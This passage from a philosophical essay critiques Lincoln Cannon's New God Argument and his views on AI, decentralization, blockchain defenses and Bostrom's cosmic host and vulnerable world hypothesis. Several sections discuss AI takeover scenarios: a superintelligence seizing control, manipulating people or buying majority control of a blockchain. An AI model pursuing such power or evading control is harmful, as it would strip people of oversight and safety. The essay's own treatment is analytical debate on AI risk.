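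Cannon (2021), in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, builds on this unpredictability in three steps:

1. **Semi-orthogonality.** The more complex an intelligence is, the less we can predict its final goals.
2. **Convergence.** Whatever its final goal, it needs resources, so acquiring them becomes an instrumental goal, one it pursues only as a means. If it can get them alone, it may or may not harm others along the way. If it needs others' help or permission, it has to plan around that need, which makes it more predictable and more trustworthy.
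3. **Decentralization.** We should therefore spread power so widely that every intelligence needs the cooperation of others.

On this view, a superintelligence's benevolence comes from the balance of power. Whatever it wanted, its neighbors could trust it somewhat as long as it needed them to get it. This is Fox's instrumental benevolence, which requires monitoring, punishment and reward. Cannon plans to maintain these through decentralization, and the benevolence would last only as long as that plan worked. By Cannon's own account, an intelligence discards an instrumental goal that no longer serves its final one, so a member that grew strong enough to manage alone would have no further reason to cooperate.

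One of the three criticisms Cannon answers in the essay is that centralized power is fragile and will eventually lose to decentralized power. He grants that this may be partly true, but replies that centralized power can do great damage quickly and humanity can't survive unlimited damage. This is a good answer, and it applies equally to anyone who hopes that evolution will weed out evil superintelligences, as Cannon was inclined to hope in 2010.

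Others object that intelligences with limited power can still act immorally. Cannon replies that morality is essentially cooperation, so whatever cultivates cooperation cultivates morality. But members of a group can cooperate with one another while harming outsiders. A pirate crew, for example, may elect its captain and divide its plunder fairly while robbing other ships.

The remaining criticism is that breaking up central power can produce tribalism and war. Cannon calls that fragmentation, since each tribe may be highly centralized inside. Real decentralization, in his view, spreads power throughout a system by design, though no central power needs to start it. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the Decentralization Assumption harder to support. Besides predicting that no one will rule everything, Cannon has to predict that superhumans will probably achieve the carefully designed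 kind of decentralization and avoid a standoff among a few armed blocs.

### Testing the three options

Suppose someone gives extinction a 35% chance, survival with centralized power 35%, and survival with greater compassion 30%. These cover every case, but Cannon's logic requires "probably" to mean more than 50%, and none of the three reaches that, so all three of his options are false. The Creation Argument has the same problem.

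The repair is easier here because we can read the last two options as claims about what happens if humanity survives, which has a 65% chance. Given survival, the chance of centralization is 35/65, or about 54%, and the chance of compassion is 30/65, or about 46%. The Singleton Hypothesis and the three-way premise are then both true. Someone with these numbers should accept Cannon's Alignment Assumption and reject his Decentralization Assumption. In general, if every surviving civilization either centralizes power or becomes more compassionate, the two chances add up to at least 100%, so at least one must exceed 50% unless both are exactly 50%.

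On this reading, the Compassion Argument no longer needs the Courage Assumption. Its conclusion describes what superhuman civilizations would be like if any existed, so a person who expects humanity to destroy itself could still accept it.

The argument depends instead on the claim that civilizations which decentralize power become more compassionate. If this is only usually true, the conclusion can fail even when the Decentralization Assumption holds. Suppose there is a 60% chance that we decentralize power, and a 70% chance that a civilization which does so is more compassionate than ours. The chance of getting compassion this way is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Singletons could raise the total above 50% if more than one in five were compassionate. But Cannon can hardly count on that, because his reason for distrusting singletons is that nobody can predict what they will do.

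### Compassion for whom?

Cannon defines compassion as the capacity to refrain from thwarting others' goals or to assist with them. Wójtowicz questions what compassion would be worth among posthumans who no longer suffer. Given his definition, Cannon can reply that beings who never suffer still have goals, which others can help or obstruct.

But someone can have the capacity to help without being willing to. A jailer with the keys is more able to help a prisoner than a passerby is, yet he may never do it. Taken literally, the definition of compassion as a capacity would make superhuman civilizations more compassionate just because they were more powerful. Cannon obviously means more than this, so compassion has to include what a civilization tends to do.

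In version 4.0, Cannon says that decentralized superhumans would cooperate to an extent "practically indistinguishable from compassion". That may be true among partners who need each other. Wójtowicz asks whether this cooperation would extend to animals or artificial intelligences, and the three steps don't imply that it would extend to anyone too weak to be needed. The citizens of democratic Athens, for example, shared power widely among themselves but kept slaves.

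Fox used horses to make a similar point about the limits of instrumental benevolence. Cannon answered that the animal rights movement is growing in influence. The movement is a fair example of kindness toward the weak, but it doesn't support Cannon's later theory, because horses didn't bargain for this concern. Some people simply came to care about animals, which is Fox's axiomatic kind of benevolence. Perhaps humans learned to care about others by cooperating with equals, then extended that care to animals. Even so, Cannon would need a reason to expect the same of minds whose goals he thinks we can't predict.

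The gap matters most for a creator. A civilization that runs our world on a computer could rewrite us or switch us off, and it is hard to see what it would need from us. An intelligence that needs no cooperation is relatively unpredictable and untrustworthy, by the reasoning of the 2021 essay. So the theory meant to show that God is trustworthy gives us grounds to distrust any being with a creator's power over us. Other members of the creator's civilization could restrain the creator on our behalf, but only if they already cared about created worlds.

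Cannon used to have an argument about how creators would treat their creations. At Sunstone in 2008, Bradford and colleagues reasoned that a civilization that creates worlds would know the Creation Argument and conclude that it probably had a creator too. It would then treat its creations as benevolently as it hoped its own creator would treat it. Bostrom had suggested that fear would be the motive, since a creator might reward or punish the beings it made based on how they treated their own creations. Bradford and colleagues preferred love as the motive, comparing creators to parents who care for their children without needing a threat.

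Unlike version 4.0, this addresses the imbalance of power directly. Its weakness is that it depends on what creators guess about their own creators. Fear encourages them to be kind only if they think kindness earns the reward, and they may have no more evidence about that than we do. Creators who act from love don't need to guess, but then the argument assumes the benevolence it was supposed to establish. In *New God Argument Version 2.0*, Cannon (2010) cut the three charity arguments to one. He kept the weapons argument because it "lends itself best to the formal argument", and said the others might still have merit. In the experimental *New God Argument Version 3.0*, Cannon (2014) tried again to connect creators with their creations. Posthumans in this version would share their creations' experience and so feel more compassion for us than we can imagine. He went back to destructive capacity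 the next year.

### Would a compassionate civilization make this world?

The traditional problem of evil is to explain why an all-powerful and benevolent God would allow so much suffering. Cannon's problem is milder because his creators are not all-powerful. The philosopher Barry Dainton also appeals to created worlds in *Natural evil*, where he argues that evils such as disease and earthquakes look intractable only because our technology is primitive, and that far more advanced civilizations will be able to make worlds. If limited beings made ours, we don't have to explain why a perfect being would give it flaws. But Cannon still has to explain why creators who are supposed to be more compassionate than we are would make a world with childhood cancer, when plenty of ordinary people would refuse to.

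David Pearce, a transhumanist philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, doubts that posthumans would run ancestor simulations. In *Objections*, on his website HedWeb, he argues that "running an ancestor-simulation" sounds plausible only when described that way, and not when we ask whether our descendants are likely to recreate Auschwitz, slavery and torture. He expects greater intelligence to include greater empathy, and thinks that anyone who really understood what it is like to be burned as a witch would never inflict it again.

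Pearce considers the reply that a creator might accept the suffering because most people are glad to be alive. He answers that computing resources are finite, so each world like ours takes the place of a happier one, and beings who could build paradises would have no reason to build this instead. If posthuman motives are beyond our understanding, he says, we have no basis for expecting posthumans to simulate their ancestors at all. He takes the existence of suffering as strong evidence that our descendants will never run simulations with conscious people in them.

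Pearce's argument brings Cannon's two conclusions into conflict. Suppose 60 of every 100 superhuman civilizations are more compassionate than ours, but only 6 of those 60 are willing to create worlds like this one, compared with 20 of the other 40. If all 26 make the same number of such worlds, a world like ours has only a 23% chance of having a compassionate creator, even though most superhuman civilizations are compassionate.

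In *Compassion Argument*, Cannon says he respects Pearce "a great deal" despite their differences. His theology offers an answer to the point about paradises. In the story of the council in heaven, God's purpose is to raise new creators, and a world without risk would not produce any. If so, Pearce's happier worlds are not better versions of ours, because they would not serve that purpose. The disagreement is then about whether people need this much danger to become compassionate and creative. Some hardship plausibly helps, but it is much harder to see what a child who dies of cancer at two has gained. Cannon would have to rely on resurrection to give her the rest of her life. He also wants humanity to cure cancer, so he can't think people will always need the disease, though he may think they need the work of overcoming it.

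In *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must*, Cannon (2013) calls the argument for benevolence a probabilistic generalization and expects evil superintelligences to arise at least from time to time. He connects this with scripture, in which Christ would raise everyone together as joint heirs and Satan would raise himself above everyone else, and with Brigham Young's teaching that every earth has both a redeemer and a tempter. In his view, good keeps a general advantage over evil but never annihilates it. He concludes that people will always need technical defenses and moral education, since science and technology are necessary for a good future but not sufficient.

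This explains cruelty better than it explains earthquakes, unless the tempter causes those too. It also leaves open whether a benevolent god made our world. A believer may have other reasons to think so, but someone relying only on the Compassion Argument has to count the world's suffering as evidence against it.

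## Cannon on artificial intelligence and concentrated power

In the New God Argument, decentralization is a prediction about our superhuman descendants, but when Cannon writes about artificial intelligence, he recommends it to people alive now. On 19 March 2026, he wrote that "our rapidly increasing power will probably destroy us" unless we spread that power and cooperate in using it.

Two weeks earlier, Cannon had described the danger differently in *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion*. There he says the central risk is that machine intelligence "diverges from human interests", and that the remedy is "intimate integration" of humans and machines. In December 2024 he had called singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a machine with interests opposed to ours does the most damage when nobody can check it, but the remedies are harder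 to combine. People whose minds depended on a few AI systems would struggle to resist whoever ran those systems, so integration could produce the singleton that decentralization should prevent. Cannon says integration must be communal and have a shared purpose, which he expects religion to supply. These conditions describe the result he wants, but they don't settle who would control the machines.

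### The risk, and the case against a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was far too little and wanted to "shut it all down" because he expected superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone. The transhumanist philosopher Max More opposed both proposals. He argued that China and Russia would ignore a pause, that hardware would accumulate during it and cause a sudden jump afterwards, and that competition among many AIs would probably keep any one of them from ruling.

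In *AI Apocalypse*, Cannon (2023) agrees with Yudkowsky about the risk and with More about the remedy. He thinks a moratorium would fail because secretive groups would carry on, helped by cheaper hardware and better algorithms. But he says Yudkowsky is "probably also right about the eventual destruction of humanity", unless a superintelligence aligned with human values already exists, and he refers readers to the New God Argument for that possibility. For readers who find that argument unconvincing, Cannon's position implies that humanity will probably be destroyed and that a moratorium would not prevent it.

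### A child of human minds

In *Our Spiritual and Technological Evolution*, Cannon (2023) describes AI as an extension of human intelligence rather than something alien. He says it embodies the human spirit, "both the beautiful and the ugly", as technology always has. Today's language models fit this description because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. But a system's origins don't determine its later goals, and by Cannon's own Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis those goals become harder to predict as the system grows more complex. Cannon himself says AI is an extension of us "for now". He wants humans and machines to change together until nobody can tell them apart, rather than to preserve the kinship by "shackling" AI with all-too-human values.

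By 2025 Cannon was describing humanity's relationship to AI as parenthood. In a speech on AI in Istanbul, Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, had warned against idolatry and against letting a small group of developers dictate AI's moral compass. Cannon (2025), in *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, praises the speech and goes much further. He says humanity is to AI as God is to humanity, so AIs are our "spirit children". Mormon scripture treats agency as something that intelligence can gain or lose by degrees, and he thinks AI might gain it with our help. He warns that AI will embody our vanity if we worship it and our cruelty if we enslave it.

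Gong had called AI a tool and said it "cannot create God". Cannon thinks "tool" is a poor word for anything that might have a moral compass, and says AI should become "God with us". That same month, he gave a talk in the form of a prayer, *Prompting God* (2025), on how humans and AI might create together. He has also interviewed AI models about his religion, from GPT-3 in 2021 to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

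A child who can choose good can also choose otherwise. According to the notes to the Christian Transhumanist Association's interview with him, Cannon holds that you can't be genuine friends with someone who is incapable of being your enemy. Creating a superintelligence with that freedom would repeat the risky plan from the council in heaven, with humans in God's place. But Cannon's God starts out far more powerful than his children, whereas human parents would soon be weaker than the superintelligence.

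### Rocks, toilets and chatbots

Cannon (2022) wrote *Is Google AI Sentient?* in June 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. He distinguishes a weak sense of the word from a strong one. In the weak sense, anything that reacts to its surroundings is sentient, including the chatbot and even a flush toilet. In the strong sense, a sentient being is conscious of feelings, and Cannon says nobody can prove that about a chatbot, or even about another person. He leans toward a weak panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious to some degree. He imagines that it might feel like something to be a rock, though nothing like being human, and notes that rocks have spirits in Mormon theology.

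Google said that its conversational models "are not sentient". Cannon calls this wrong, partly because the models react to their environment. But Google surely meant "sentient" in a stronger sense, and reacting to the environment is not evidence of that, since a toilet does it too. Panpsychism doesn't help much either, because even if everything is slightly conscious, we still need to know whether a chatbot can suffer. Cannon suggests that similarities in anatomy and behavior can guide us, but for language models the two conflict. Their conversation resembles ours because they learned from it, while their hardware is nothing like a brain.

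Cannon's main reason for taking AI consciousness seriously is practical. He says that imagining other things are conscious makes him more considerate, which benefits him even if he's wrong. He cites Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, in which people who abuse robots degrade themselves. He is probably right that such cruelty degrades people, but someone who wrongly thinks a system is conscious may hesitate to shut it down when it is dangerous. Cannon does allow for limits, and he walks on rocks and switches off desktop computers with a clear conscience. However, he gives no rule for the AI systems that people argue about.

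### Blockchain against the singleton

Cannon's policy proposal begins with a burglary. Chinese hackers had broken into American telecommunications networks, and Cannon (2024), in *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, warns that the next intruder may be a superintelligent AI, which would use everything it learned to manipulate and enslave people. He reasons as follows:

1. **Central power attracts attack.** Giving the president more power to fight back makes matters worse, because whoever captures the government then captures more. Cannon calls the US government in its current form "the world's juiciest target for superintelligence".
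2. **Rules can divide power without abolishing law.** This is what he means by formal decentralization. The separation of powers among the branches of government is an early example, and so is the division between federal and state authority.
3. **Dividing power further takes new technology.** The printing press, and later radio and television, made it possible to spread power as widely as we do now.
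4. **Blockchain is the most promising candidate.** A blockchain is a record that many computers hold in common and update by agreed rules, so that no single operator can rewrite it. People already use blockchains to move money, and experiments in governance, communications and law have begun.

The point about targets is a good one, since a country is easier for an attacker to control if one office controls everything. However, dividing power helps only if the parts don't all fail together. Fifty state governments that run the same software may share the same flaw. Blockchains have a similar weakness, because anyone who gains most of a network's computing power, or most of the money its users have staked, can generally take over the record. A rich superintelligence might buy that majority.

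Keeping records is also different from exercising power. A blockchain could record a public vote to shut down an AI system, but somebody would still have to enter the data center and turn it off. Cannon admits that he doesn't know what the new forms of governance will look like. He also acknowledges blockchain's history of scams and money laundering. But he thinks anyone experimenting with decentralized government must learn to cope with bad behavior, and he would rather they learned before AI "upends everything around us".

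### A second council in heaven

Cannon presents the same policy in religious terms in *The Second War in Heaven* (2024), a talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. In this second war, humans take the part of the gods and AIs take the part of the spirits. Some AIs offer to align with humanity, submit to tests and receive upgrades as they prove trustworthy. Another promises to upgrade everyone without losing any, and asks for humanity's power in return. Meanwhile, people argue over whether to speed up or slow down AI, and whether to concentrate it or spread it out.

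Cannon draws a principle he calls "qualified agency" from the original story. In that story, the gods gave bodies, and with them new abilities, to spirits who were willing to rise together, but withheld them from those who wanted to rise above the rest. He therefore advocates "decentralized acceleration" of AI, and rejects both slowing all AI down and speeding all of it up.

In practice this might resemble a licensing system, in which an AI gains new powers as it passes tests. Such a system needs a judge, though, and in the story the judges are gods strong enough to throw a third of the spirits out of heaven. Cannon emphasizes that there are many gods, but they act together and nobody can overrule them. A human institution that could withhold upgrades from every AI on Earth would look a lot like a singleton. Cannon also worries about how humans would use their power over AI. He quotes Joseph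 Smith's prophecy that bloodshed before Christ's return may arise "through the slave question", and suggests that a second war in heaven could begin that way.

Cannon had assigned the roles of Satan and Christ more directly two years earlier, in *Roko's Basilisk and Technological Theology* (2022). There he interviews an AI about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who failed to help create it. Cannon considers the basilisk a real danger, for much the same reasons he considers Satan one. He sees both as projections of the human potential for evil, which he traces to placing ourselves above others. He associates good superintelligence with Christ, a name he uses for a whole community as well as for Jesus. Good superintelligence, in his account, makes "more genuine creators" rather than extending its own control as evil superintelligence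 does.

This test concerns how power is arranged more than how anyone uses it, so a kind dictator would fail it. In *As One of Us*, a post from later in 2026, Cannon discusses a proposal that challenges the test with LincGPT, an AI assistant trained on his writings. According to the proposal, rulers become tyrants because they can comprehend only a faction, whereas a superintelligent ruler could understand and even empathize with practically everyone. The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis provides an answer, because it is possible to understand people without caring about them, as a good con artist does.

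The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times in 2025 that fear of catastrophe could lead to a totalitarian world state, which he associated with the Antichrist. In *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, Cannon (2025) agrees that the biblical figure represents centralized power, a counterfeit savior who promises "peace and safety". But he doubts Thiel's claim that technology has stagnated, and points out that AI could strengthen central power as easily as weaken it. He concludes that "indiscriminate acceleration" is as much a temptation as excessive caution.

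The two men may also differ over regulation. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Thiel's Antichrist as a regulator of technology and climate. Cannon wants regulation, as long as no single authority controls it, and he is wary of companies as well as states. The articles listed in his *Decentralization and Governance* include a warning about "technofascism" at high-tech corporations. After a microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing lifespans of 150 years, Cannon responded with *Autocracy, Not Transhumanism, Is the Real Threat* (2025).

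### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom's 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* asks how our AI should behave if a "cosmic host" of greater powers already exists. Cannon (2024) summarizes it at length in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*. The host might consist of distant civilizations, the operators of a simulation, or gods. Bostrom thinks some such host probably exists, since there are several ways one could. Its members may have worked out norms for cooperating despite their different goals, and we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms.

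The host may therefore want us to build superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", meaning modest, lawful and cooperative. Bostrom compares this to raising children to be good citizens. He suggests that the host may care more about whether we succeed than how soon, and that it might oppose us if we seemed likely to build something that violated its norms.

Cannon restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". He says Bostrom's paper makes it harder for transhumanists to be atheists, since even a thinker who isn't "remotely religious" now believes that superhuman intelligence probably exists. But Bostrom's host may be a single entity. If nothing could check that entity, it would be a singleton, which Cannon identifies with Satan. A host with many members could also keep peace among them while caring little about us. In either case, it would be prudent to respect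 a powerful host's rules, but that doesn't imply that the host is compassionate.

Bostrom's preference for sureness over speed also poses a problem for decentralized acceleration. If 100 groups each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 99% chance of building a good citizen, the chance that all 100 succeed is only about 37%. Cannon would presumably reply that the good superintelligences could restrain the bad ones. That would work only if they could do so before a bad one did irreversible harm.

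### If anyone could destroy the world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world where people could easily make nuclear bombs from common materials. Among billions of people, somebody would use one. Bostrom argues that a civilization that draws a black ball can probably save itself only through extremely effective policing and global governance, which are close to what Cannon fears most. Bostrom doesn't claim that the urn certainly contains a black ball, and he recognizes that a tyrant could use such powers.

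This is the strongest case against Cannon's policy, and his own early work contains most of it. His 2008 talk describes a planet-destroying weapon that costs a few dollars. Such a weapon is a black ball, and greater average kindness would not be enough for people to survive it. If only one person in a billion wanted to use the weapon, that would be about eight people alive today. Needing other people's cooperation would not stop someone who wants to end everything, because it restrains only people who have plans for the future.

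Decentralization works better against milder dangers. AI models that anyone can download may help criminals break into computer networks, but thousands of separate organizations can improve their own security without a central power. This example is less reassuring about weapons that have no comparable defense and need to work only once.

Cannon doesn't mention the vulnerable world hypothesis in any of these posts. He comes closest to a reply in *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, where he considers the complaint that decentralization helps bad actors. He blames exploitation on "failed passive governance or anarchy" and says that formal decentralization must include its own regulation.

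This may be enough against ordinary crime, but the regulators would have to stop every attempt everywhere to prevent a black ball, and an attacker could move to wherever enforcement was weakest. Cannon's argument against a moratorium makes this objection harder to answer, because if secretive groups can evade a ban backed by governments, they can probably evade decentralized rules too. He could still say that a world government with the power to stop everyone would be the greater risk, because a tyranny that gained that power might never end. To show this, he would need to estimate how easy mass destruction is likely to become, which he doesn't do.
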